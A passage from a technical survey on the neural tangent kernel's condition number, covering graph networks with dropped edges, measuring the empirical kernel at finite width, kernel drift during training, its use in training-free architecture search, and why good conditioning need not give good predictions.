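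They checked this on a graph of 18 nodes and 21 edges from MUTAG, a data set of molecules, with three fully connected layers per round. After x fully connected layers in total, the differences between normalized entries stayed below e^(−0.15x), both without residual connections and with them around the fully connected layers. With residual connections around the averaging, the bound was e^(−0.11x), which takes about 36 percent more layers to shrink by the same factor.

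Huang and colleagues tested graph networks on three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, in which the nodes are scientific papers and the task is to predict their topics. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven topics. They trained graph networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer and 2 to 29 layers for 300 epochs. Both training and test accuracy fell sharply with depth. The fall in training accuracy is consistent with the growth of κ, although they did not report κ.

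### Dropping edges

Since the proof requires a connected graph, Huang and colleagues propose breaking the graph up by removing random edges. An earlier method, DropEdge, tunes the removal rate, while their version, Critical DropEdge, sets the rate using random graph theory. Keeping each edge of a complete graph on n nodes with probability 1/(n − 1) leaves about n/2 edges. At this critical probability, the largest connected piece has about n^(2/3) nodes. At a higher probability, one piece contains a fixed share of all nodes, and at a lower one, the largest piece has about log n nodes.

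For a graph with |V| nodes and |E| edges, they therefore keep a fraction |V|/(2|E|) of the edges and draw a new selection for each training iteration. This fraction is 25 percent for Cora, 35 percent for Citeseer, 22 percent for Pubmed and 7 percent for Physics, a network of 34,493 authors linked by joint papers.

The theoretical case for this rate is weak. The critical probability applies to complete graphs, whereas in other graphs it depends on how unevenly the edges are distributed. More importantly, disconnecting a graph does not prevent the kernel matrix from becoming singular. Averaging still makes the nodes within each connected piece alike, so any piece with two training nodes produces a null direction in the deep limit. Selecting edges anew at every iteration can help, because nodes that share a piece in one iteration may be apart in the next. Huang and colleagues have no theorem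 for this case. In their computed example with dropped edges, the kernel entries no longer converged to a single value, but this alone does not make κ small.

Their much stronger headline result, 82.6 percent test accuracy on Cora at 32 layers, comes from JKNet, an architecture that feeds the features of every layer directly to the output. The 20.1 percent it is compared with comes from an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN). The table gives the test accuracy on Cora in percent.

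| Network and edges | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, all edges | 79.8 | 73.2 | 36.3 | 20.1 |
| GCN, DropEdge | 80.4 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 22.1 |
| GCN, Critical DropEdge | 82.0 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 24.7 |
| JKNet, Critical DropEdge | 82.5 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

Dropping edges helps the ordinary network at moderate depth but does not make it accurate at 32 layers. JKNet reaches 79.9 percent at 16 layers even with all edges, so most of the benefit at large depth comes from the architecture. The critical rate also has no clear advantage in these results. The 8-layer GCN was about 77 percent accurate on Cora whether 25, 30 or 35 percent of the edges remained.

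Training curves are more direct evidence of trainability. Training loss fell faster and to a lower level with Critical DropEdge than with DropEdge or with all edges kept, both for an 8-layer GCN on Cora and for a 12-layer GCN on Citeseer.

Huang and colleagues also computed predictions for infinitely wide graph networks by kernel regression, which solves for the fully trained network without taking gradient steps. With all edges, the infinitely wide GCN still reached 73.8 percent accuracy on Cora at 32 layers and 72.6 percent at 64. Critical DropEdge raised the accuracy at 64 layers to 74.0 percent. The kernel of a deep graph network thus retains useful information about the nodes. Gradient descent is slow to learn this information when κ is large, which may partly explain why the finite network reached only 20.1 percent.

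### Shortcuts from many layers to the output

JKNet's kernel explains its resistance to depth. If the output is a sum of separate random readouts from every layer, the kernel matrix at infinite width is the sum of the matrices for the individual readouts. None of these has a negative eigenvalue, so if the matrix for an early layer is invertible, the later layers cannot make the sum singular. At the edge of chaos, κ can then grow at most polynomially with depth, even if the matrices of the deepest layers are nearly singular.

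Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-induced NTK*, study a related architecture without a graph, whose output sums the features of K + 1 evenly spaced layers through fixed connections. They define a kernel from the gradients at these layers and prove that its value for two inputs converges to a Gaussian random variable as K and the depth grow. They multiply each gradient by the layer's weight matrix before taking inner products. The resulting kernel is not the NTK as defined here and does not appear in the equation for the training outputs.

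For leaky ReLU and random data like those in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Tian and colleagues bound the smallest eigenvalue from below by a constant times the input dimension d, or by a constant if inner products are divided by d. They state that the constant in this bound does not depend on depth. However, their proof uses the contribution of the last connected layer, which is exponentially small in depth because they assume weights so small that every layer shrinks its input by at least a fixed factor. Using the first connected layer instead would avoid this decay.

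For activations with values between −1 and 1, such as tanh, they also prove that for any two inputs the largest singular value of the kernel, a matrix with one row and column per output, is at most

K(2K + 1)w²/6,

where w is the largest width. Leaky ReLU is unbounded, so the two results do not apply to the same network and give no bound on κ. If both did hold for one network, κ would grow at most quadratically with the number of connections at fixed width. Tian and colleagues further prove that their kernel stays constant during training, but only if the width grows faster than K², so the result still requires very wide layers.

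## Measuring the condition number in networks of finite width

In a network of finite width, one can measure κ from the empirical NTK, the kernel computed from that network's gradients. The result depends on the random initial weights and the choice of inputs, and it can change during training.

### Computing the empirical NTK

For a network with one output and P parameters, backpropagation gives the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at each of n inputs. Stacking these gradients as rows produces an n-by-P matrix J, and the empirical NTK matrix is JJᵀ. Computing its condition number κ requires no labels or training.

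A classifier with k outputs has k gradients per input, so the full matrix has nk rows and columns. At infinite width, the entries for two different outputs are zero and the matrix consists of k copies of Θ along the diagonal, so κ is the same as for a single output. At finite width, the outputs share their hidden layers and their gradients are not exactly perpendicular. To get an n-by-n matrix, one can keep a single output, average the k blocks on the diagonal, or take the gradient of the sum of all outputs. None of these methods can give a larger κ than the full matrix, but their values can differ, so measurements are comparable only if they use the same method.

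According to Golikov and colleagues, computing the gradients takes time proportional to nk passes through the network, and multiplying them together takes n²k²P operations. For 1,000 images, ten outputs and a million parameters, J has 10 billion entries, which fill 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the multiplication takes about 10¹⁴ operations. In 2021, Novak and colleagues proposed a method that multiplies the kernel by a vector without multiplying gradients in pairs, which reduces the total time to about n²k passes. In a fully connected network, one pass takes about P multiplications, so this method is roughly k times faster. A convolutional network uses each weight at many positions, so a pass takes more multiplications and the speedup is smaller.

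The full matrix for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten outputs would have 250 billion entries and take up a terabyte of memory. Finding all its eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so in practice researchers measure κ on a small batch.

### Batch size and near-duplicate inputs

Adding inputs never lowers κ, so κ for a batch is at most κ for the whole training set, and usually much smaller. For example, the edge-of-chaos limit for n inputs is (n + 2)/2, which is 17 for a batch of 32 but 25,001 for 50,000 inputs. Values of κ are therefore comparable only between batches of the same size.

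Golikov and colleagues note that an estimate from a random subset can be noisy as well as biased. Near-duplicate inputs make both problems worse, because a single pair with nearly parallel gradients can determine κ for the whole data set. Suppose 50,000 images contain one such pair. A random batch of 32 has about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of including both images, and a batch of 1,000 has about a 1 in 2,500 chance. Almost every batch gives a moderate κ, and averaging over batches doesn't reveal the problem. If many images have near-duplicates, some batches include a pair and others don't, so κ varies widely between batches.

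### Rounding error

In the common 32-bit format, numbers have a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If rounding changes a symmetric matrix by an error matrix E, each eigenvalue moves by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. This bound is typically proportional to λ_max, so rounding hardly affects the largest eigenvalue, but the error can exceed the smallest. With 32-bit numbers, a κ above about 10⁷ is therefore unreliable, and the computed smallest eigenvalue may even be negative. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is about 10¹⁶.

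In the ordered phase, κ reaches the 32-bit limit quickly as depth increases. In the earlier example with χ₁ = 0.569, the growth estimate 1/(Lχ₁ᴸ) is about 700,000 at depth 30 and 160 million at depth 40. Rounding can also turn the zero eigenvalue of a singular matrix into a tiny positive one, which makes the computed κ finite.

One remedy is to compute the singular values of J directly, without forming JJᵀ. They are the square roots of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is √κ instead of κ. If the gradients are accurate, 32-bit arithmetic can then measure a κ of up to about 10¹⁴.

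### Variation between random starts

Even with exact arithmetic, the empirical κ can differ from its infinite-width value. The smallest eigenvalue is more sensitive to finite width than the largest. For the two inputs 3° apart in a two-layer ReLU network, it depends mainly on the neurons that are active for exactly one of the two inputs. Only about one neuron in 60 is, or about nine in a network with 512 neurons. Because these neurons are so few and their output weights are also random, the smallest eigenvalue varies across random initializations with a standard deviation of about 59 percent of its mean. The largest eigenvalue averages over all the neurons and varies by only about 8 percent.

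Reducing the variation in the smallest eigenvalue to 10 percent takes about 18,000 neurons. For closer inputs, the required width grows in inverse proportion to the angle between them, and so roughly in proportion to κ. Measuring κ reliably therefore takes a wider network when the kernel matrix is badly conditioned.

Depth adds to the variation. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, studied fully connected ReLU networks whose depth L and width M grow together at a fixed ratio L/M. They measured the variation of a diagonal kernel entry by the average of its square divided by the square of its average, which equals 1 if the entry is the same for every random initialization.

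The source of the variation is a product of many random factors. At σ_w² = 2 and without biases, a ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of its input by a random number with average 1 and mean square 1 + 5/M. After L layers, the average of the product is still 1, but its mean square is (1 + 5/M)ᴸ, or about e^(5L/M). The lengths of the gradients vary in a similar way on their path back through the network. Adding up the contributions of all layers, Seleznova and Kutyniok obtain the ratio

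e^(5r)/(2r) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/(4r)], with r = L/M,

in the chaotic phase, and a longer formula with slower growth at the edge of chaos. The table gives values computed from both formulas, taking the input dimension equal to the width at the edge of chaos.

| Depth divided by width | Edge of chaos | Chaotic phase | Ordered phase, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1 |
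| 0.5 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 23 | 56 | 1 |

At the edge of chaos, a network with 20 layers of 200 neurons has a ratio of 1.26, so the standard deviation of the diagonal entry is about half its average. Experiments with 500 random starts per network, at widths of 100, 200 and 500, agreed closely with the formulas. The off-diagonal entries varied slightly more than the diagonal ones and followed the same pattern across the phases.

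These results concern individual entries of the matrix, not the condition number κ. If a random initialization doubles every entry, κ stays the same. Part of the variation in the entries is shared scaling like this, because inputs become alike in the deep layers of a ReLU network and their signals then grow or shrink together. The formulas can therefore overstate how much κ varies at the edge of chaos.

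In the ordered phase, the variation of the kernel's entries can understate the variation of its smallest eigenvalue. The networks have trainable biases that start at zero, so the kernel is the sum of a part from the weights and a part from the biases. According to the formulas of Seleznova and Kutyniok, the relative variation of the weight part doesn't depend on σ_w², so it is as large in the ordered phase as in the others. But the weight part shrinks to zero with depth, which leaves the bias part, most of which comes from the last few layers. For example, the gradient with respect to the output bias is exactly 1 for every input. Much of what makes the entries stable is therefore the same for all inputs, whereas the smallest eigenvalue depends on the differences between inputs.

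### How width must grow with depth

Making the layers wider towards the output limits the accumulation of random factors. Terjék and González-Sánchez study networks at the edge of chaos with activations of the form as + b|s|, in which the k-th hidden layer has k²m neurons. If the relative variance that each layer adds is inversely proportional to its width, the total is proportional to

(1/m)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

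which is below 1.65/m at any depth. With equal widths M, the corresponding total is L/M, which grows without limit.

They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the empirical matrix and its limit is at most of order

(1/Δ² + L√k) c²/√m

with probability at least 1 − O(1/m). Here k is the number of outputs, Δ is the nonlinearity measure from the section on activations, and c is (|a| + |b|)/√(a² + b²). The result assumes that no two inputs are parallel, and both matrices carry a factor of 1/n. The absolute value has a larger Δ than ReLU and a smaller c² (1 instead of 2), so its bound is tighter. Since the limiting kernel's entries also grow in proportion to L, the relative error in the matrix stays of order 1/√m as the network gets deeper.

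With m = 100 and ten hidden layers, the last hidden layer of such a network has 10,000 neurons, and the connections between hidden layers contain almost 200 million weights. Terjék and González-Sánchez argue that quadratic growth is both necessary and sufficient to approximate the limit accurately.

The bound requires an even larger width for κ. In the deep limit with ReLU, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix scaled by 1/n is about 3L/(4n). The error bound is of order L/√m, so it guarantees an accurate smallest eigenvalue only if m is much larger than n². The direct lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue described earlier need far less width, but they don't show that the eigenvalue is close to its limit.

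### What happens once training starts

An accurate κ at initialization predicts the speed of training only while the kernel stays roughly constant. Seleznova and Kutyniok calculated how much a diagonal entry of the kernel matrix changes in the first step of gradient descent on a single example. With a constant learning rate, the expected relative change tends to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase as depth and width grow together. Hanin and Nica had shown in 2020 that it grows exponentially with L/M at the edge of chaos. The constant learning rate exaggerates the difference between the ordered and chaotic phases, because the highest usable rate falls exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase.

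The first step is also a poor guide to the rest of training. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, using the optimizer Adam. The kernel changed substantially, even in the ordered phase. Entries for two images of the same digit grew relative to those for different digits, so the matrix developed a block for each class.

Such changes can speed up training. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) compares a network's training loss with the loss it would have had if its kernel had stayed at its initial value. The network trained significantly faster than predicted from the frozen kernel. Scaling the initial kernel up to the size of the final one did not close the gap, so the change in the kernel's structure, as well as its size, contributed to the speed.

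We also cannot tell from κ at initialization how far the kernel will move. Terjék and González-Sánchez consider a family of scalings that runs from the kernel regime to one in which the hidden layers learn features even at infinite width. Networks with any of these scalings have the same NTK at initialization, and therefore the same κ, but their kernels behave very differently during training.

### Cross-entropy and the limits of a constant kernel

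With the squared loss, the error signal reaches zero when the outputs equal the labels, and the weights then stop moving. Cross-entropy has no such stopping point. Consider one training input with label 1, output f and a constant kernel value λ. The network assigns the label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so the error is 1/(1 + e^f), and gradient flow gives

df/dt = ηλ/(1 + e^f).

For large t, the output grows like ln(ηλt) and the error falls like 1/(ηλt). The error never reaches zero at a finite output, and the integral of its size over training time grows like ln t. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues on the constant kernel requires this integral to stay bounded as the width grows, so it covers any fixed training time but not infinite training time.

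Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that for fully connected and residual ReLU networks with two classes, the empirical NTK cannot stay close to its limit forever. Suppose it stayed arbitrarily close to the limiting kernel at all times in wide enough networks. The limiting kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ₀, so the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical matrix would also stay above some positive constant. The loss would then fall to zero, which requires the outputs at every training input, and hence the parameters, to grow without bound in magnitude. But in these networks the NTK grows without bound along with the outputs, which contradicts the assumption.

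Their theorem shows that, at any finite width, the largest gap between the two kernels during training is at least λ₀/(2n²). With λ₀ = 1 and n = 1,000 training inputs, this bound is only 5 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem rules out uniform convergence over all training times, but it doesn't show that the drift is large. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel tends to infinity.

The kernel's drift is clearer in the experiments. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons was trained on six points with alternating labels around a circle. Its outputs kept growing over 10,000 epochs, and the kernel moved away from its initial shape. In a network of width 500 trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, selected kernel values were still changing after 100,000 epochs.

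The kernel drifts slowly in wide networks. In the kernel regime, changing the output of a network of width N by f moves each weight by roughly f/√N, and the kernel's relative change is about the same size. Since f grows only like ln t, where t is the training time, a very wide network must train for an enormous time before its kernel changes much.

For the early part of training, κ keeps its meaning under cross-entropy. If oᵢ is the predicted probability of label 1 and eᵢ = oᵢ − yᵢ is the error, then

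deᵢ/dt = −η oᵢ(1 − oᵢ)(Θe)ᵢ.

When the initial outputs are near zero, every oᵢ is about ½ and every factor oᵢ(1 − oᵢ) is about ¼. The error then shrinks as it does with the squared loss, but four times more slowly, and the same κ applies. Later in training, the factors approach zero for examples the network classifies confidently and remain near ¼ for uncertain ones. From then on, κ no longer determines the pace of training, even if the kernel hasn't changed.

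### Ranking architectures before training

Neural architecture search looks for the best network in a large set of candidates, called the search space. Training every candidate takes a great deal of computation, so a quantity that predicts accuracy before training would be useful. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) proposed κ for this purpose. Its method, TE-NAS, measures κ on a batch of 32 images for each of three random initializations.

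They tested κ on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 convolutional networks with known test accuracies. Kendall's τ between κ and accuracy was −0.42. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the network with the smaller κ was therefore more accurate in about 71 percent of pairs.

The negative sign is expected, since a small κ means better trainability. In their account of the method, Golikov and colleagues say that a small condition number implies poor trainability, because they define it as the smallest eigenvalue divided by the largest. Their formula for the convergence rate is correct, but this conclusion is wrong under the usual definition.

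TE-NAS combines κ with the number of regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space, with a different linear function on each. This number measures how complex a function the network can represent and, used alone, had a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy. The search starts from a network that contains every candidate operation on every connection. In each round, it tests how removing each operation would change the two measures, ranks the operations by each change, adds the two ranks, and removes the least important operation from each connection. NAS-Bench-201 has five operations and six connections, so the search compares 30 candidate operations instead of 15,625 complete networks.

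On CIFAR-10, the search took about half an hour on one graphics processor and found networks with an average test accuracy of 93.9 percent, compared with 94.37 percent for the best network in the collection. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a search in a different space took four hours and found a network with a top-1 error of 24.5 percent, similar to the results of searches that used far more computation. An ordinary residual network, designed by hand, reached 93.97 percent on CIFAR-10. It also did better than TE-NAS on a reduced version of ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-100.

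κ contributes only modestly to these results. On CIFAR-100, searching with κ alone gave 69.25 percent accuracy, the number of linear regions alone gave 70.48 percent, and both together gave 71.24 percent. Chen and colleagues point out that the two measures concern how well a network fits its training data. The measures predict test accuracy in NAS-Bench-201 because training and test accuracy are strongly correlated there. That correlation need not hold elsewhere, as the deep chaotic networks in the earlier CIFAR-10 grid show.

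### Tests on other search spaces

*Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the correlation on NAS-Bench-201 and then repeated the test on other search spaces, with 1,000 random architectures from each search space. The table shows Kendall's τ for CIFAR-10, with the sign of κ reversed so that a positive τ means a smaller κ goes with higher accuracy.

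| Search space | κ at initialization | Label-gradient alignment after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DARTS | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| ENAS | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| NASNet | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A correlation between 0.01 and 0.16 means that κ ranks 51 to 58 percent of pairs correctly, little better than chance. These search spaces contain more complicated architectures than NAS-Bench-201, so the original result does not seem to carry over to harder cases.

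When Mok and colleagues divided the networks in NAS-Bench-201 into ten groups by accuracy, the correlation within most groups varied strongly with the sample of architectures. The measured κ also depends on whether batch normalization is in training or evaluation mode. Training mode computes the statistics from the current batch, so the gradient at one image depends on the other images, while evaluation mode uses fixed statistics. Evaluation mode generally worked better for κ, while training mode worked better for two other measures derived from the NTK. The theory does not clearly justify either choice.

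Mok and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to changes in the kernel during training. In the networks they tracked, the correlation between the current kernel and the initial one dropped rapidly during the first epochs and then levelled off. They therefore proposed label-gradient alignment, which measures how closely the kernel's entries match a matrix with 1 for two images of the same class and −1 otherwise. After one epoch of training, this measure predicted accuracy much better than κ did at initialization. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changing kernel, because label-gradient alignment also uses the labels and κ does not.

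Counting parameters is a simpler way to choose an architecture than computing κ, and it needs neither gradients nor labels. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics*, repeatedly drew 100 random architectures and picked the one with the smallest κ or the one with the most parameters. On NAS-Bench-201, choosing by parameter count gave an average accuracy of 93.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 70.1 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.9 and 66.6 percent for κ, and took 3 seconds instead of 181. The two were about equal on the reduced version of ImageNet.

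Part of the apparent success of κ may come from the parameter count. Networks with more parameters tended to have a smaller κ, with a correlation of 0.36 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.30 on NAS-Bench-201. When Yang and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters, the training-free measures they tested performed much worse.

κ did better in a larger comparison. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) used several training-free measures to choose networks for ImageNet from another search space, averaging over three runs. The choice based on κ reached 73.63 percent accuracy, the best of these measures, compared with 73.08 percent for the number of arithmetic operations and 72.87 percent for the number of parameters. But computing κ took 37 hours of processor time, while counting parameters took 0.03 hours. A search that trains one large shared network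 reached 74.39 percent in 200 hours.

Golikov and colleagues defend κ as a way to filter out hopeless candidates, which can help a search even if κ can't identify the best network. This is consistent with κ's weak performance among networks of similar accuracy. It also fits the theory, in which a very large κ signals slow training, while a moderate difference in κ between two networks can easily come from the choice of batch or the random initialization.

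Even this use is in doubt for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Li and colleagues cite a search that applied κ to such networks successfully, but Zhou and Zhu, in *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformer*, found measures based on the NTK ineffective there. They attribute this to the fact that the kernel mainly measures how well a network learns low-frequency signals, the parts of an image that vary slowly from place to place, and is little affected by fine detail.

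## Why good conditioning does not ensure good predictions

The condition number κ depends only on the training inputs, so it does not measure how new inputs relate to them. A network can fit every training label quickly and still give almost the same output for every new input. Increasing the depth can lower κ while making predictions worse.

### The mean predictor

For a new input x, let k(x) be the list of limiting-kernel values Θ(x, x₁), …, Θ(x, xₙ). If Θ is invertible, an infinitely wide network fully trained with the squared loss has the output

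f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀(X) is the list of its starting outputs on the training inputs. Starting outputs average to zero over random initializations, so the average prediction is k(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y. The mean predictor P is the matrix with one row k(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹ for each new input, and the average predictions are Py. At a training input xᵢ, k(xᵢ) is a column of Θ and the formula returns exactly yᵢ.

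Hayou and colleagues point out that multiplying the kernel by a constant leaves P unchanged. The growth of the kernel's entries with depth therefore doesn't affect predictions, which depend only on the ratios between entries.

In the deep limit, Θ has a on the diagonal and b off it, and every entry of k(x) is b. The average prediction is then

nbȳ/(a + (n − 1)b),

where ȳ is the average label. The input x has dropped out. If the labels average to zero, the prediction is zero at every new input, although the network fits the training set perfectly. Otherwise it is a constant, equal to 0.998ȳ for 1,000 inputs and the edge-of-chaos ratio b/a = 1/3.

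At finite depth, the prediction still responds to nearby training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are perpendicular to one another and their labels average to zero. A new input is 3° from xᵢ and perpendicular to the rest. If r is the kernel value between the new input and xᵢ, divided by a, the prediction is

yᵢ(r − b/a)/(1 − b/a).

For a ReLU network at critical initialization, this is about 0.89yᵢ at depth 10, 0.42yᵢ at depth 100 and 0.05yᵢ at depth 1,000. Over the same depths, with 20 training inputs, the condition number κ improves from 10.2 to 8.5 to 7.8.

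### Narrow and wide Gaussian kernels

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/h), whose bandwidth h sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Take two training inputs on a line, −1 and 1, with labels −1 and 1. Kernel regression then predicts

(e^(−(x−1)²/h) − e^(−(x+1)²/h))/(1 − e^(−4/h)).

| Bandwidth h | κ | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
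|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.504 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.500 |

When the bandwidth is narrow, the kernel is close to zero for any two different training inputs. The kernel matrix is therefore almost the identity, which is well conditioned, but the prediction is nearly zero except close to a training input. Xiao and colleagues compare the chaotic phase to a kernel with bandwidth 1/L, which shrinks as the depth L grows.

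With a wide bandwidth, all kernel values are close to 1 and κ is large. Xiao and colleagues compare the ordered phase to a bandwidth of 2ᴸ. The numerator and denominator of the formula both shrink in proportion to 1/h, so their ratio approaches the straight line through the two training points. Gradient descent reaches this sensible prediction slowly. At h = 10,000 and a learning rate of 1/λ_max, it takes about 23,000 steps to reduce the error to 1 percent.

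### Predictions in the three phases

In the chaotic phase, Θ is close to a times the identity, so the average prediction is roughly Σᵢ yᵢΘ(x, xᵢ)/a. The kernel values Θ(x, xᵢ) approach a common constant, which cancels if the labels average to zero. What remains is their deviation from that constant, of order Lχ(c*)ᴸ. Since a grows like χ₁ᴸ, Xiao and colleagues find that predictions shrink like

L(χ(c*)/χ₁)ᴸ.

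In the earlier chaotic example, χ₁ is 1.139 and χ(c*) is 0.909, so the exponential factor shrinks by a factor of e every 4.4 layers. By depth 50, κ for 1,000 dissimilar inputs has fallen to 2, but the estimated predictions are about 340 times smaller than at depth 20.

If the labels don't average to zero, the constant no longer cancels, and its contribution shrinks only like χ₁⁻ᴸ, so it eventually outweighs the part that depends on the input. A classifier with unequal class sizes then assigns every new input to the most common class.

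A single network's prediction also includes its random initial output. In the chaotic phase P tends to zero, so f_∞(x) tends to f₀(x), and training leaves the output at a new input almost unchanged. This happened in the deep chaotic networks of the earlier CIFAR-10 grid, which fitted every training image but classified new ones no better than chance.

At the edge of chaos, the gap between the kernel matrix's diagonal and off-diagonal entries grows in proportion to the depth L, while the differences among off-diagonal entries stay bounded. For labels that average to zero, predictions therefore decay like 1/L. Xiao and colleagues use this slow decay to explain why critically initialized networks with thousands of layers can still generalize.

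The 1/L rate applies to a fixed training set, and a large training set delays it. Suppose 10,000 images fall into ten equal classes, with images of the same class 45° apart and images of different classes 75° apart. In a ReLU network of depth 300, the kernel entries for same-class pairs are higher by only about 0.94, compared with a gap of about 221 to the diagonal. But a new image has 1,000 classmates, whose contributions add up, and the average prediction is

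940/(940 + 221) ≈ 0.81

times the correct label, with labels shifted to average zero. It falls to a tenth of the label only at about 11,000 layers.

In the ordered phase, Θ approaches a constant matrix, but its inverse magnifies the remaining differences exactly as fast as they shrink. If A is the matrix of these differences after division by Lχ₁ᴸ, and k_A(x) the corresponding list for a new input, the limit that Xiao and colleagues derive can be written as

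m + k_A(x)ᵀA⁻¹(y − m**1**), with m = (**1**ᵀA⁻¹y)/(**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**),

where **1** is the all-ones list. The network first fits a constant m and then interpolates what is left of the labels, using information about the inputs that survives at any depth. This assumes that A is invertible and that training runs to completion. Since κ grows exponentially with depth, a deep ordered network stopped after a realistic number of steps has learned little more than the average label.

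Average pooling over d image positions, which raises κ, has the same trade-off. In the chaotic phase, it divides the diagonal's excess by d, which makes predictions about d times larger. For 32-by-32 images and the chaotic example above, this increase offsets about 31 layers of decay. In infinite-width calculations on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues also found a band of ordered networks in which flattening was much more accurate than pooling.

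### Tiny outputs can still classify

A prediction of 10⁻¹¹ is useless as an estimate of the label 1, but it has the right sign. As Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) show in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, a classifier that uses only the sign can therefore work even as the outputs tend to zero. They consider networks without biases and inputs on the part of a d-dimensional sphere where no coordinate is negative. The infinite-depth classifier depends on the mean of the activation φ(z) and of its slope φ′(z) for a standard normal z:

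- If both means are zero, the classifier copies the label of the nearest training input.
- If only the mean of φ is zero, it takes a weighted vote in which a training input at distance r has a weight of order r^(−α) when r is small.
- If the mean of φ is not zero, as for ReLU, it generally chooses the most common class.

The exponent is α = −2 ln(E[φ′(z)]²)/ln(E[φ′(z)²]). When α = d, the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest achievable as the training set grows. For d = 2, the cubic activation (z³ + (√6 − 3)z)/√12 meets this condition. ReLU shifted to mean zero and rescaled has α ≈ 1.62, which is too small when d ≥ 2, so distant training inputs have too much influence.

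The cubic activation has χ₁ = 2, so the condition number κ tends to 1 while the classifier is asymptotically optimal. Good conditioning and accurate classification can therefore occur together, at least for the mean predictor. This predictor is the average of infinitely many trained networks, so it leaves out the random output that each network has at initialization. In a single deep network, that random output would hide the tiny signal.

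### The depth experiment on MNIST

Hayou and colleagues compared their infinite-width predictions for MNIST, computed from 10,000 images, with those of finite networks. They trained the finite networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in batches of 128, for 100 epochs at depths 3 and 30 and for longer at depth 300. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where "chance" means about 10 percent.

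| Network and depth | Kernel regime, edge of chaos | Kernel regime, ordered phase | SGD, edge of chaos | SGD, ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU, 3 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| Fully connected tanh, 3 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Convolutional ReLU, 3 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Fully connected ReLU, 30 | 97.0 | chance | 97.6 | chance |
| Fully connected tanh, 30 | 97.3 | chance | 97.9 | chance |
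| Convolutional ReLU, 30 | 98.6 | chance | 99.0 | chance |
| Fully connected ReLU, 300 | chance | chance | 98.1 | chance |
| Fully connected tanh, 300 | chance | chance | 98.5 | chance |
| Convolutional ReLU, 300 | chance | chance | 99.4 | chance |

The failures in the ordered phase are consistent with a numerically singular matrix. The initialization has a weight variance of 0.01, which for ReLU gives χ₁ = 0.005. At depth 30, χ₁ᴸ is about 10⁻⁶⁹, far below the relative rounding error of 64-bit numbers, so the computed entries lose the differences that the ordered phase's useful limit depends on.

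The failure at depth 300 on the edge of chaos has a different cause. The limiting matrix is invertible, and for 10,000 images and ReLU its condition number κ is about 3,334, low enough to solve the equations accurately. The exact solution fits every training label, so a test accuracy of 10 percent reflects poor generalization, not a singular matrix.

Hayou and colleagues attribute the failure to the kernel's trivial limit. That limit predicts poor generalization, but the 1/L decay alone does not explain chance accuracy at depth 300. Shrinking all ten outputs by the same factor doesn't change which is largest, and in the ten-class example above, predictions at this depth still have 81 percent of their correct size. Unequal class sizes or numerical errors accumulated over 300 layers may have contributed.

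Finite networks of depth 300 trained with SGD learned to classify new digits, slightly more accurately than networks of depth 30. *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime*, by Hayou and colleagues, reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, where SGD at depth 300 reached 58 percent accuracy with a fully connected tanh network and 76 percent with a convolutional one. A fully connected ReLU network reached only 30 percent, down from 56 percent at depth 30.

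Hayou and colleagues conclude that the kernel regime cannot explain the performance of deep networks. Their results do show that the limiting kernel poorly predicts what these finite networks learn, but they don't identify the reason. The empirical NTK of a deep finite network can differ from its limit at initialization and change during training, and either effect could help the network generalize.

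### A reassessment of the wide and deep limits

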